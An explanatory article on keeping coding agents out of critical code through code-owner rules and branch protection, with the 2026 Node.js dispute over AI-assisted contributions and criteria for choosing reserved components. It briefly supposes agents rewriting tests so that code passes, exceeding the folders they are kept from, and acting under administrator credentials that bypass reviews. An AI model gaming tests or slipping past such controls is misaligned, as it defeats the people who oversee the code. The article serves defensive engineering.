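# Reserving critical software components for human authorship and ownership

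## What it means to reserve a component, and how code-owner rules work

Reserving a software component means that only people may write its code, or that a named person must approve every change to it. Restrictions on who may change sensitive code are older than AI, but they have gained a second purpose with the spread of coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction. As agents write a growing share of software, some teams want people to keep control of the parts where a mistake would do the most harm. These are usually login code, cryptography, the configuration for deploying a program to servers, and the code that monitors the agents.

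A small online shop might keep its code in one repository, a shared store of a project's files and their full change history. The `auth` folder holds the login code, which checks passwords and tracks who has signed in. The `crypto` folder holds the routines that encrypt customers' data, and the `deploy` folder holds the configuration that sets which servers run the shop, what secrets they receive and which networks can reach them. The `ui` folder holds the user interface, including its pages, buttons and colours. If an agent misplaces a button, a customer complains and somebody moves it back. But one wrong comparison in the agent's login code could, without changing how the page looks, let a stranger sign in as any customer.

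The team might therefore let agents change `ui` freely, let them propose changes to `auth` and `deploy` that a specialist has to approve, and keep them out of `crypto` altogether.

How a team enforces this depends on how a change reaches the live shop. A developer or an agent starts a branch, a separate line of work, and edits the files there without touching the version that customers use. They then open a pull request, a proposed change that waits for checks and review. In review, somebody other than the author compares the old and new lines, then approves the edits, comments on them or requests changes. Merging adds the change to the main branch, from which the team builds the live shop. Agents can now do most of these steps by themselves, so the controls that matter to a team are mainly at the merge.

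### Writing, owning and approving

People who say they "keep humans in charge" of their login code may mean any of three rules, which are easy to confuse.

Human authorship means that a person, not an agent, writes the code. In the shop, this rule applies to `crypto`, where a developer must work out the routine and type it without a draft from an agent. Human ownership means that a named person or team answers for a component and decides which changes enter it, no matter who wrote them. Human approval requires only that some person agree to each change before the merge.

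Any of these can hold without the others. A developer may have written every line of a component and then left the company, so the code has a human author but no owner. The owner of `deploy` may let routine version updates go in once they pass automatic tests, so the component still has an owner but no person approves each update. On a team where any colleague's approval counts, a designer can approve a change to the login code without owning it or understanding much of it. How much an approval shows about what the approver read depends heavily on deadlines.

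The best-known figure on AI-written code comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Nobody has measured the share across the industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), though respondents to a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. By October 2026, Pichai said the percentage was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito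 por IA já não faz*).

In Pichai's description, humans no longer write three quarters of new code, but they still approve it. His wording does not specify whether the engineer who approves a change is also responsible for the component. Code-owner rules are the usual way to combine these roles.

### How a code-owner rule works

GitHub, a widely used site for hosting repositories, lets a team list its code owners in a plain text file named CODEOWNERS. The details below come from GitHub's *About code owners*. They matter because a team can easily believe it has protected a folder when it has not.

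Each line of the file is a code-owner rule, made up of a file path pattern followed by one or more owners, who may be individuals or teams. The pattern `/auth/` matches everything in the `auth` folder at the top of the repository, including subfolders. Without the leading slash, `auth/` matches a folder of that name anywhere in the repository. The pattern `*.js` matches every file ending in `.js`, `docs/*` matches files directly inside `docs` but not in its subfolders, and `*` alone matches the whole repository. Patterns are case-sensitive, so `/Auth/` does not match the `auth` folder.

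Several lines often match the same file. GitHub then applies only the last matching line, even if an earlier one is more specific.

A team that wants two owners for a path has to name both on one line, because if they are on separate lines with the same pattern, only the later line counts. Only one of the two owners has to approve a change. Similarly, if the owner is a team of thirty, any one member can approve it. A line with a pattern but no owner cancels any earlier ownership of the matching files, so anyone with write access, the permission to change the repository, can approve changes to them.

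GitHub takes the code-owner rules from the base branch, the branch that the pull request would be merged into. An agent that edits CODEOWNERS in its own pull request therefore cannot loosen the rules for that pull request, because the old copy applies until the merge. Working from a fork, a separate copy of the repository under another account, does not avoid the rules either when the pull request goes back to the original. However, each branch has its own copy of the file, so a team that keeps a careful list on its main branch may have an outdated one, or none, on the branch from which it ships releases.

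Most errors in the file remove protection. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax. If a line names a team that does not exist or lacks write access, GitHub assigns no owner. GitHub does not load a file of 3 MB or more, so none of its rules apply. GitHub shows syntax errors only to people who open the file on its site and to programs that request a list of them.

Even a CODEOWNERS file without errors only triggers requests for review. When a pull request changes an owned file, GitHub automatically notifies the owners. If the pull request is a draft, GitHub waits until the author marks it as ready. The file alone doesn't stop a colleague from merging without the owners' review.

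That modest default fits the original purpose of code-owner rules, which was to find the right reviewer. The Linux kernel project has long had a MAINTAINERS file that lists who looks after each part of the system, so that contributors know where to send their changes. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, keeps files named OWNERS in its folders. GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) credited Chromium's files as the inspiration and said the feature was needed mainly because "it's not always clear who should review files". It introduced the compulsory version as an extra for projects with stricter review. Teams that now use code-owner rules to hold back coding agents rely on this compulsory version.

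### Making approval compulsory

A code-owner rule only requests a review unless an administrator makes that review mandatory through branch protection, a group of settings that control what may enter a branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the administrator first requires approving reviews for pull requests, then enables "Require review from Code Owners". A pull request that affects an owned file then cannot enter the branch until an owner of that file approves it. The protection covers only the branches that the administrator names, individually or with a pattern such as `*release*`.

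By default, repository administrators are exempt from the requirement, and so is anyone whose role includes permission to bypass branch protections. The setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" extends the rules to them. If a team leaves this setting off, the requirement restricts only ordinary developers' changes to its login code, and an agent using an administrator's credentials is also exempt.

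Since November 2021, administrators have also been able to deliberately exempt particular people and teams from the pull-request requirement. GitHub (2021) gave the example of an automated process that makes changes through the site's programming interface. In 2021 that meant a script doing something predictable every night, perhaps updating a version number. If a team later lets a coding agent use the same account, the exemption covers something much less predictable, but the settings look the same.

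Approvals can also go out of date. Suppose the owner of `auth` approves a pull request on Monday and an agent adds three more edits to it on Tuesday. By default, Monday's approval still counts. One optional setting dismisses an approval whenever new edits alter the proposed change. Another keeps earlier approvals and requires only that someone other than the person who made the latest edits approve them. GitHub recommends dismissal to teams that worry about "hijacked" pull requests, in which somebody adds unapproved content to an already approved change. Agents may push new edits within minutes of a reviewer's comment, which makes the case for dismissal stronger than it was when people wrote all the code.

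If a reviewer requests changes and is then unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the blocking review, unless the team restricts that power to particular people. GitHub extended this restriction to rulesets, the newer form of these settings, in July 2026 (*Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026). Unlike branch protection rules, several rulesets can apply to a branch at once. Only one branch protection rule applies at a time, and it can be hard to tell which.

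Rulesets also offer a required reviewer rule, which is stronger than the code-owner rule. It lets an administrator require a set number of approvals from a named team for chosen files and folders. *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026), GitHub's February announcement, gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. A CODEOWNERS line cannot require this, because one owner's approval always satisfies it. An organisation can also apply the required reviewer rule across all its repositories, while a CODEOWNERS file covers one branch of one repository. GitHub presents the new rule as an addition to CODEOWNERS, which it still recommends for recording who owns what and for naming individuals.

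The CODEOWNERS file is itself an ordinary file in the repository, so anyone with write access can propose an edit to it. If the file has no owner, a change that removes the identity team as owner of the login code doesn't need that team's approval. GitHub therefore advises teams to put the file in the `.github` folder and name an owner for the file or the whole folder.

### A worked example

Here is a complete ownership file for the shop, stored as `.github/CODEOWNERS` on the main branch.

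```
*            @shop/engineers
/auth/       @shop/identity
/crypto/     @shop/security
/deploy/     @shop/platform
/ui/
/.github/    @shop/security
```

The first line makes the general engineering team the default owner. Lines two to four assign three sensitive folders to specialist teams. Line five leaves the user interface without an owner, so anyone with write access can approve changes there. Line six assigns the folder containing this file to the security team. In this example, the administrator requires at least one approving review, requires code-owner review on the main branch, and has removed the exemption for administrators.

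A developer asks an agent to add a "remember this device" option to the login page. The agent opens a pull request that changes `auth/session.ts`, which sets how long a customer stays signed in, `deploy/production.yml`, which passes that duration to the servers, and `ui/login.ts`, which displays the tick-box.

Lines one and two both match `auth/session.ts`. Line two comes later, so a member of the identity team has to approve. Lines one and four match `deploy/production.yml`, so a member of the platform team has to approve. Lines one and five match `ui/login.ts`, but line five lists no owner, so that file needs no code-owner approval. The pull request therefore needs approval from both the identity and platform teams. If one engineer belongs to both teams, that engineer's approval covers both files. The security team doesn't need to approve, because nothing in `crypto` or `.github` has changed.

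Some weeks later a colleague notices that a new folder seems to lack an owner, overlooks the first line, and adds a default at the bottom of the file, where people tend to add things:

```
*            @shop/engineers
```

The new line matches every file in the repository, and it comes last. All six lines above it stop having any effect. If the agent opened the same pull request now, the requirements would be these:

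| File | Approval needed under the six-line file | Approval needed after the seventh line |
|---|---|---|
| `auth/session.ts` | A member of the identity team | Any member of the engineering team |
| `deploy/production.yml` | A member of the platform team | Any member of the engineering team |
| `ui/login.ts` | Anyone with write access | Any member of the engineering team |

Approval from one engineer, who may never have worked on login code, would now be enough to merge the whole change. The specialist lines are still in the file, so a reader who skims it will see `/auth/` next to `@shop/identity` and feel reassured. GitHub won't highlight the seventh line because its syntax is valid.

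The shop had one chance to stop this, when the colleague proposed the seventh line. The six-line copy still applied, and line six required the security team's approval for the edit. Without line six, the default in line one would have covered CODEOWNERS itself, and any engineer could have approved the change. Once the seventh line is added, the next edit to CODEOWNERS needs only an engineer's approval.

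A careful security team would probably catch a second `*`, but it might well miss `*.ts @shop/frontend`, which mentions neither login nor cryptography and looks like a sensible way to send TypeScript files to the people who write most of them. If that line is added at the end of the file, the identity team loses ownership of `auth/session.ts`, and every other TypeScript file in the reserved folders also passes to the frontend team. The security team can avoid this by keeping general patterns at the top and checking what each new line overrides. A required reviewer rule for `auth` gives some protection, because it is in the repository's settings and does not depend on the order of lines in the file.

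### What a path rule leaves out

A code-owner rule maps a file path to a list of people, regardless of who or what wrote the change. In the worked example, the agent's pull request needed approvals from identity and platform, as it would have if a developer had written every line. CODEOWNERS can therefore record human ownership and, with branch protection, require an owner's approval, but it cannot specify that a human must write the code. The shop wanted to keep agents out of `crypto`, but its file can only send agent-written cryptography to the security team, which must then recognise and reject it.

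GitHub has one rule that depends on authorship, and it applies to pull requests from Copilot, its own AI product. Normally, the author of a pull request cannot approve it. When Copilot is the author, that restriction alone would let the developer who requested the work approve it without anyone else's review. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. The rule works because Copilot opens the pull request under its own identity. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop usually submits the result under their own name, so it looks to a reviewer like any other colleague's pull request. Someone else still has to approve it, but nobody can tell from the record whether a rule requiring human authorship was followed.

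The reviewer may not be a person either. In August 2026, GitHub extended Copilot's automatic code review to pull requests that bots open, including those from its own coding agent, so GitHub's AI can now both write a change and review it (GitHub, 2026). In September, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) announced a setting that counts Copilot's approval toward the required number of approvals. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen paths, so the shop could allow it only for `ui`. GitHub did not say in the announcement whether Copilot's approval can also satisfy a code-owner rule. A team that requires human approval should explicitly exclude its reserved paths from the setting, because meeting the required number no longer guarantees that a person approved the change.

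Paths are also a rough guide to what code does. If `auth/session.ts` calls a small date function in a shared `lib` folder, an error in that function can keep customers signed in for years, and under the six-line file any engineer can approve the change that introduces it without breaking a rule. The same is true if an agent builds a second login system in a new folder named `accounts`, because no line mentions that folder and the general default applies.

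Code-owner rules apply only at the merge. Until then, an agent can edit `auth/session.ts` on its branch, read any secrets left in `deploy`, and run the scripts there. To prevent that, a team needs agent permission limits, which restrict what the agent can read, write or run. Instructions in a rules file such as AGENTS.md do not block anything by themselves.

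## Three views: people write it, people own it, or automatic checks guard it

The shop's ownership file can require a specialist to approve every change to its login code, but engineers disagree about whether that is the right rule. Some want a person to write such code as well as approve it. Others don't mind who or what writes it, as long as somebody understands it and takes responsibility for it. Still others expect people to stop reading most code, and would put the effort into tests and other automatic checks.

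Many of the arguments came up in 2026 in a dispute among the people who maintain Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Websites use it on their servers, and developers use it for many of their everyday tools.

### The Node.js dispute

On 22 January 2026 Matteo Collina, a member of the Node.js Technical Steering Committee, opened a pull request titled *Virtual File System for Node.js* (2026). A virtual file system keeps files in memory and lets a program use them as if they were on disk. This is useful for tests and for packing a program and its files into one executable. Add-on packages already provided some of this, but Collina wanted it in the core, the code that comes with every copy of Node.js.

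That meant changing functions that many programs depend on. When a Node.js program opens a file, it calls a function in the built-in `fs` module. Collina added a step to those functions, and to the loader that finds a program's own code. If the path belonged to a virtual file system, the function used the copy in memory. Otherwise, it used the disk as before. He counted at least 164 places that needed this step.

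The pull request ran to about 19,000 lines. By 23 March it had grown to 11,202 lines of tests, 9,234 of code and 1,281 of documentation, counting additions and deletions together. Collina disclosed in the description that he had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, heavily and had reviewed all the changes himself. He wrote in *The DCO Debate* (2026), a post in his newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, that he had built it over Christmas 2025. The agent did the repetitive work, such as implementing every file function and setting up the tests, while he concentrated on the architecture and interface design.

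At first, reviewers treated it like any other large change. On the first day, Joyee Cheung, a fellow maintainer, pointed out that the design seemed to overlook requirements the project had collected from users four years earlier, an objection that would have applied equally if Collina had typed the code himself.

By March the argument was about AI. Fedor Indutny, a long-time core contributor, launched a petition to keep AI-generated code out of Node.js core, according to InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions*. The change.org version, *No AI code in Node.js Core* (2026), asks the steering committee to vote against allowing AI-assisted development and to refuse AI-generated rewrites of core internals. It drew at least 167 supporters.

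They first argue that the stakes are high because Node.js runs on millions of servers. They then argue that people wrote its core by hand "with care and diligence over the years", that the project's reputation rests on this public record, and that large generated changes would break that record. They also worry that a lower bar for accepted code could leave the project, which constantly takes on newcomers, with fewer people who understand the core, and they cite evidence that language models hinder students' learning.

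Their other reasons concern licensing and fairness. Everyone who contributes to Node.js accepts the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that they have the right to submit their work under the project's licence. Indutny doubted that anyone could certify this for the output of a model that was trained on code under many different licences and may reproduce some of it. He compared the agent to `cp -rf`, a command that copies files. Copying someone else's code with a tool doesn't give you the right to license it. The petitioners add that AI companies trained their models on copyrighted work and unattributed open-source code, and that reviewers shouldn't need a paid subscription to reproduce the code they are reviewing.

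These reasons don't all support the same rule. If contributors can't properly license a model's output, the project should ban it everywhere, including in tests and help pages. The complaints about training data and subscriptions also apply to the whole project. Only the argument about care and understanding applies specifically to critical code. It depends on a premise the petitioners leave unstated, that writing a line makes a person think about it in a way that reading it does not. Without that premise, the argument supports only a requirement for care, which a careful reviewer could meet.

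### Collina's answer, and the case against a ban

Collina replied that the DCO concerns the right to submit code and never how the contributor produced it. Developers already sign off on the output of template generators and on answers copied from the programming forum Stack Overflow. He cited an analysis by Chris Wright and Richard Fontana of the software company Red Hat, who noted that nobody has ever read the DCO as requiring every line to be the contributor's own creative expression. The OpenJS Foundation, the legal body behind Node.js, consulted its lawyers and had no objection.

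This establishes who is responsible for a licensing problem, but not that the contributor could have known about it. A developer who accepts an agent's code usually doesn't know where it came from, unlike one who copies an answer from Stack Overflow. Still, the foundation's opinion made the objection much weaker in practice, and the petitioners themselves called licensing "only a small part of the issue".

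Collina answered that he had supplied both care and understanding. He had made the design decisions and caught mistakes the agent introduced, and he could explain what every part of the code did. He wrote that his grandmother made pasta with a machine, and no one would have said it wasn't her pasta. He proposed asking any contributor whether they can explain the design, respond to feedback without going back to the AI, and maintain the code a year from now. This is a test of ownership, since a person could pass it without having typed a line.

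He also argued that the feature would not exist without AI, because nobody had been willing to add so many integration points by hand. That is a good reason to use an agent, but a weaker one to put the result in the core. InfoQ reported that Platformatic, which Collina co-founded, had already released the same interface as a separate package. He argued that it belonged in the core because outside packages have to alter Node.js's own functions while a program runs, which breaks easily.

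The most practical objection to an authorship rule is that nobody can enforce it. Sebastian Springer, in *Should AI implement core features in critical software?*, points out that developers already use AI for everything from finishing a line to building whole features. There is no clear line between assistance and authorship, and a maintainer who receives a small patch cannot tell whether AI assisted with it or wrote it. He also thinks a ban would further strain communities that are already short of people.

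Springer's objection is strong for an open project that accepts patches from strangers, but weaker for the shop, which knows its developers and can configure the tools on their laptops. A rule can also have some effect without being perfectly enforceable, since many people will follow a rule they could get away with breaking.

One episode during the review is relevant to both sides. As the change neared merging, another maintainer, James Snell, opened an issue titled *Virtual File System Follow Ups*, which listed ten groups of problems. The first concerned the permission model, a Node.js feature that restricts what a program may access. Collina's extra step came before the permission check, so a call to a virtual file skipped the check. The issue listed this problem as critical but left it for a follow-up.

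A petitioner could fairly say that Collina reviewed every line and still left a critical problem in place. A defender of ownership could reply that a second person found it before the merge, which is the purpose of review. The problem may not have been the agent's mistake, since Snell raised it as part of the question of whether virtual files should obey the permission model at all. There is no handwritten version of the feature to compare it with.

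### What Node.js decided

While the petition circulated, the project was drafting a general policy. On 4 March, Rafael Gonzaga of the steering committee, who posts as RafaelGSS (2026), proposed guidelines in a pull request titled *doc: create ai-guidelines and include to CONTRIBUTING*. The June wording from Node.js says contributors may use any tools they like but must understand every change and take full responsibility for it. They can never answer the question of why a change is an improvement with "I'm not sure. The AI did it." They should also acknowledge AI assistance. An earlier draft told them not to remove or modify existing tests without human verification.

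Indutny objected to the draft, arguing that generated code carries no explicit licence or attribution and so cannot count as open source. Cheung put the matter on the committee's agenda "before moving to a proper vote" and invited Indutny to present his case. In April more than 40 people met in London for a Node.js summit, where one session discussed the dispute. *Trip report* (Wu and Cheung, 2026) describes a wide range of opinions, including on whether a ban was feasible or desirable. Participants suggested asking for a short design document and a maintainer's agreement before anyone opens a very large pull request.

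The committee's minutes for May record no vote. On 6 May, the members planned to ask Indutny whether he still objected, according to *Node.js Technical Steering Committee (TSC) Meeting 2026-05-06* (du Hamel, 2026). Three weeks later, Gonzaga told the committee that two weeks had passed without communication, so they could consider the objections dismissed (Node.js, 2026). He formally dismissed Indutny's review on 29 May. The petitioners had asked for a decision on principle, but the project applied its ordinary rule for objectors who stop responding. In early July, the guidelines were still an open pull request.

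Meanwhile Collina had split off part of the code into a smaller pull request (2026), which contains 32 commits, or saved steps, dated from 30 April to 21 May. Several apply reviewers' suggestions, and one fixes faults that those suggestions had introduced. Node.js merged the pull request on 23 May, according to a comment in Deno's *feat(ext/node): add experimental node:vfs polyfill* (2026), a proposal to copy the module into Deno, a rival program. According to the 6 May minutes, Collina would wait for the AI policy "to land this", but it is unclear which version he meant. Node.js merged the smaller one while the policy was still a draft.

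The virtual file system in today's documentation is therefore a reduced version of the disputed code. A program has to create a virtual file system and call it explicitly, and the existing file functions work as before. This version leaves out the steps inside those functions and the module loader that made the original change so intrusive. Those steps remained in the larger pull request, which was also still open in early July.

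The Node.js documentation lists the module as experimental and added in version 26.4.0. Developers initially had to enable it with a special option. The early test release of Node.js 27, published on 29 October 2026, no longer requires the option, as Mammino and Casciaro report in *What's new in Node.js 27*.

Node.js accepted a large amount of AI-assisted code into its core, but as a separate module that existing programs can ignore. Nobody in the May minutes gave that as the reason for the split, and smaller changes are easier to review whoever writes them. Still, the outcome resembles a compromise that an Anthropic engineer had proposed the year before.

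### Agents write the edges, engineers understand the core

Erik Schluntz, who researches coding agents at Anthropic, had Claude write all his code for two months after he broke his hand. In Anthropic's 2025 talk *Vibe coding in prod*, he recommended giving agents the leaf components, which nothing else depends on, and making sure that engineers still deeply understand the core components, which much other code depends on.

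In 2025 he estimated that AI could do tasks that take a person about an hour, and said that this length was doubling every seven months. He argued that a person can check an hour's work line by line, but that agents would soon produce a day's or a week's work at a time, and anyone who insisted on following each step would slow them down.

Schluntz then argues that people can judge most of what matters about software by using and testing it. The exception is technical debt, meaning design shortcuts that make code harder to change later. He knows of no good way to measure it without reading the code and being an expert in it. Debt in a leaf component affects only that component because nobody builds on it, while debt in a core component also affects whatever people build on it next.

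Schluntz's position is milder than the petition in two ways. He asks engineers to understand the core, which they might do without writing all of it. He also treats the boundary as temporary. He already trusted the Claude 4 models with much more than he had trusted their predecessor with, and he expected agents to get better at writing code that others can extend.

Schluntz's line doesn't fully suit the shop because he draws it to protect future maintenance, while the shop is worried about intruders. A password-reset page could let a stranger into any account even if nothing depends on it. Schluntz treats security as a separate matter of judgement, so whoever directs the agent has to know enough to tell what is dangerous. He doesn't think people without technical knowledge should build a business from scratch this way. He would like platforms to supply ready-made payment code and leave only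 the user interface to the agent. This would in effect reserve the payment code and make the platform's engineers its owners.

### People own it, whoever wrote it

Defenders of human ownership think the petitioners should protect ownership rather than authorship. A component's author may have left years ago, but its owner is available to answer questions about it today.

The Linux kernel's developers, who created the DCO, have rules for coding assistants. As Collina describes them, only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated and check the licensing, and an "Assisted-by" line discloses the AI's help. Collina doesn't mention any parts of the kernel being reserved for hand-written code.

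LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, also allows AI assistance, but its policy says AI should not take on a "good first issue", the label that projects put on easy tasks for newcomers. When the Node.js maintainers were drafting their guidelines, Cheung recommended borrowing this rule. Such tasks are usually the least critical work in a project, but LLVM reserves them so that people can learn. This addresses the petitioners' worry about future maintainers more directly than a ban on AI in core internals, where few newcomers begin.

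Cheung also made the best argument for framing the rules around people's duties. The Node.js draft included prompting tips, which she wanted removed because such advice "might age like milk". She wrote that the part a human must play stays constant. Her version of the rule on responsibility doesn't mention AI and applies to every line "regardless of how it was created". Snell also approved the guidelines. He found some details unnecessary but accepted them because they were recommendations, not hard requirements.

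The companies that sell coding agents have their own reasons to prefer this arrangement. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Christoph Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read each one for clauses on ownership, liability, data and acceptable use. The providers consistently gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. OpenAI tells users to evaluate the output themselves, with human review where appropriate. GitHub makes users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the customer has paid, whichever is greater.

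So if an agent's mistake lets strangers past the shop's login page, the shop can expect to bear most of the loss, which is a strong reason to have someone in charge of the login code. But the terms only make the customer responsible. They don't require any particular engineer to read or understand the code. Treude also doubts that the terms suit agents that make long chains of changes with little supervision. The terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own action, however much the agent decided itself.

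Developers themselves seem to accept the responsibility. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and kept 242 usable responses, 171 from regular users of coding agents. Respondents disagreed about how much work to hand over, but both users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers must be accountable for an agent's mistakes. The researchers recruited through personal networks and LinkedIn groups, and nearly two thirds of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the sample does not represent any wider population.

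Responsibility can exist only on paper. An owner with forty pull requests waiting can approve them all without reading them, and the record will look the same as if they had read each one. Collina accepts that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it. Participants at the London summit also named reviewers' limited time as a problem that AI makes worse. They discussed enforcing code ownership so that more people would review, but Wu and Cheung note that this is awkward in a project that runs on volunteers. Knowing who approved a change also doesn't undo the harm if a stranger has already signed in as one of the shop's customers.

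### Checks guard it, and nobody has to read it

If people can't read everything, one response is to make reading unnecessary. Schluntz goes further in this direction in the same talk. He wants developers to be able to "vibe code" serious products, in the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's sense of forgetting that the code even exists, as long as they don't forget the product too.

His first comparison is with compilers, which translate the code people write into machine instructions. He supposes that many early users distrusted compilers and read the output to see whether it looked like what they would have written. This became impossible as programs grew, and few people read the output today.

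The comparison has limits. The rules of a programming language fix what a program means before a compiler translates it, whereas an agent starts with a request in ordinary language that leaves much undecided. Many people also use the same compiler, so somebody is likely to notice its errors, but the agent's code may run only in the shop.

Schluntz's other comparison, with management, is stronger. A chief executive who can't do accounting checks a few figures they understand, and a product manager who can't read the code uses the product. Managers have always had to supervise experts whose work they couldn't do, and he thinks programmers aren't used to it. But the chief executive can also hold the accountant responsible, with a lawsuit if necessary. Under the terms that Treude studied, customers have very little recourse against the maker of a coding agent, so they have to rely more on the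 checks.

Schluntz's main example is a 22,000-line change to the code that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, a way of training AI models by rewarding good results. Claude wrote much of the change. People spent days working out the requirements and guiding Claude. They also designed stress tests for stability and made the system's inputs and outputs easy for a person to check, so they could verify that it worked without reading all of the code.

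It is a good demonstration for that kind of system, but it is weaker evidence about login code. The system ran entirely offline, which is why Schluntz was confident that the change could not create a security problem. An attacker at the shop's login page will try inputs that nobody thought to test. Unless a machine-checked proof covers every possible input, passing the tests only shows that the code handles the cases somebody chose. In the Node.js dispute, tests ran 92.3% of the lines in Collina's original change, but Snell still found that it bypassed the permission model.

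A supporter of automatic checks could answer that people miss such things too, and that a test at least runs the same way every time. That is a fair point against treating human approval as proof, but it also means that it matters who writes the tests. Schluntz finds that Claude, left to itself, tends to write tests that are too closely tied to its own implementation. He often asks for just three tests of the whole feature, one for normal use and two for errors. An agent that can rewrite both the code and the tests can make almost anything pass. A team that stops reading its login code would therefore have good reason to reserve the tests for people.

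Even Schluntz does not argue that people can stop reading critical code. He excludes the core architecture because of technical debt, and his best example was safe partly because outsiders couldn't reach it. His argument is about how much code people can leave unread as agents and checks improve.

Before their survey, Ververs and colleagues analysed what four well-known engineers, Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison, had published about their work with agents, mostly in blog posts from 2025. The engineers' approaches fall at different points between these positions. All four made the architectural decisions themselves and held themselves fully responsible for the result, but they described that responsibility differently. Ronacher holds that he remains responsible even when AI wrote the code. Hashimoto exercises his responsibility by making a final judgement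 before he ships anything, while for Willison it means delivering code that he has proved to work. Steinberger, who runs many agents in parallel, looks after the architecture and verifies selectively.

Selective verification means some code ships without a close reading. Steinberger would still call himself its owner, but the petitioners would probably say nobody had taken proper care of it. The four described their methods in public, so they may also be more careful than most. The earlier writings had treated some planning work as purely human, but by 2026 the survey respondents treated it as a task to share with the agent.

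### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether it is fair to use models trained on other people's code. Evidence won't settle that. But much of it turns on five questions of fact:

1. **Which components merit reserving?** The petitioners would protect the whole core of Node.js. Schluntz would go by how much other code depends on a component, and a security team would probably ask what an attacker could do with it. These tests can pick out quite different files.

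2. **Does human authorship or ownership make critical code safer?** The case for authorship needs hand-written code to have fewer serious defects than agent-written code that a person has carefully reviewed. The case for automatic checks needs the difference to be small once the checks are good.

3. **Do coding agents keep to the limits that people set for them?** A rule that keeps agents out of `crypto` is worth little if they can find a way in. The problem is worse for a team that relies on tests, because an agent that gets at the tests can remove the only protection.

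4. **Do organisations keep to their own rules under deadline pressure?** Hand-writing a component takes time that an agent could save, and so does reading a long pull request properly. Automatic checks cost less each time they run, but a manager in a hurry can switch them off.

5. **Can owners still understand a component when it depends on code that an agent wrote and nobody read?** Schluntz's division assumes that engineers can know the core well while paying little attention to the rest. If understanding fades when people stop writing code, or if the core itself calls code that nobody knows, the owner's approval means less than it appears to.

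## Which components merit reserving

The shop reserved `auth`, `crypto` and `deploy` because mistakes there looked especially serious, but that reasoning doesn't help it much in deciding whether to reserve a new folder for refunds. Published guidance uses at least five criteria: how much other code depends on a component, whether it guards a security boundary, whether its failures are irreversible or dangerous to people, whether its faults escape tests, and whether it governs the agents themselves. Each criterion works poorly for some fairly ordinary code.

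### Code that much else depends on

Anthropic's Erik Schluntz uses this criterion when he gives agents the leaf components and asks engineers to understand the core. Amazon Web Services applies a version of it in *Balancing speed and safety*, a set of controls for coding agents that recommends human approval for most pull requests, especially for "high-blast-radius" code, whose failure would have wide effects.

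Dependence is easy to measure, and measuring it doesn't require estimating how dangerous a component is. Each file begins by naming the other files it uses, so a short program can count how many files rely on a given one, directly or through others.

But the number of files that use a component is a better guide to its maintenance costs than to its danger, which the count can overstate or understate. Two hundred files in the shop might use the function that puts a currency sign in front of a price. If an agent breaks that function, the sign appears in the wrong place on every page and somebody fixes it within the hour. No other file uses the script that erases accounts two years after customers close them, so it ranks last, but one wrong date in it could erase the accounts of current customers.

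### Code that guards a security boundary

A security boundary is a point where software settles whether a person or program may get at something. ANSSI, the French national cyber security agency, bases an unusually specific list on this idea. In ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, dated April 2024, the agency strongly recommends against using generative AI to write blocks of code for three kinds of module:

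- cryptography, which for ANSSI includes authentication, encryption and signatures
- the management of users' and administrators' access rights
- the processing of sensitive data

ANSSI defines a block in a footnote as a complete set of instructions, such as a whole function or script. A developer could therefore presumably accept an AI suggestion that finishes a line of a login function, but not one that supplies the whole function. This rule distinguishes assistance from authorship, a distinction Springer thought was missing, though it would be hard to enforce.

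The list is older than today's coding agents, such as Claude Code, which came out in early 2025 according to eu-LISA's *Generative AI in Software Development* (2026). But CERT-FR (2026), the French government's computer emergency team, still refers readers to the guide in its review of threats involving generative AI. ANSSI has also published newer advice with BSI, its German counterpart. Their October 2024 recommendations on programming assistants call for risk analysis, investment in quality assurance and checks on generated code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted German-French Recommendations for the use of AI programming assistants*. Their *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) recommends limiting the access rights of systems built on language models and keeping critical decisions under human supervision.

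A list of modules can omit vulnerable code, because attackers can use any code that handles their input. Suppose an agent writes the page in `ui` that displays product reviews, and the page inserts each review exactly as the customer typed it. An attacker can then post a review containing a small program, which runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page and can place orders in their name. Displaying reviews is not cryptography, access control or the processing of sensitive data, so ANSSI's list does not cover the page. But the third item, the processing of sensitive data, could cover most of the shop if the team reads it literally, because the order history, delivery labels and customer-service screen all contain names and addresses.

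### Failures that nobody can undo

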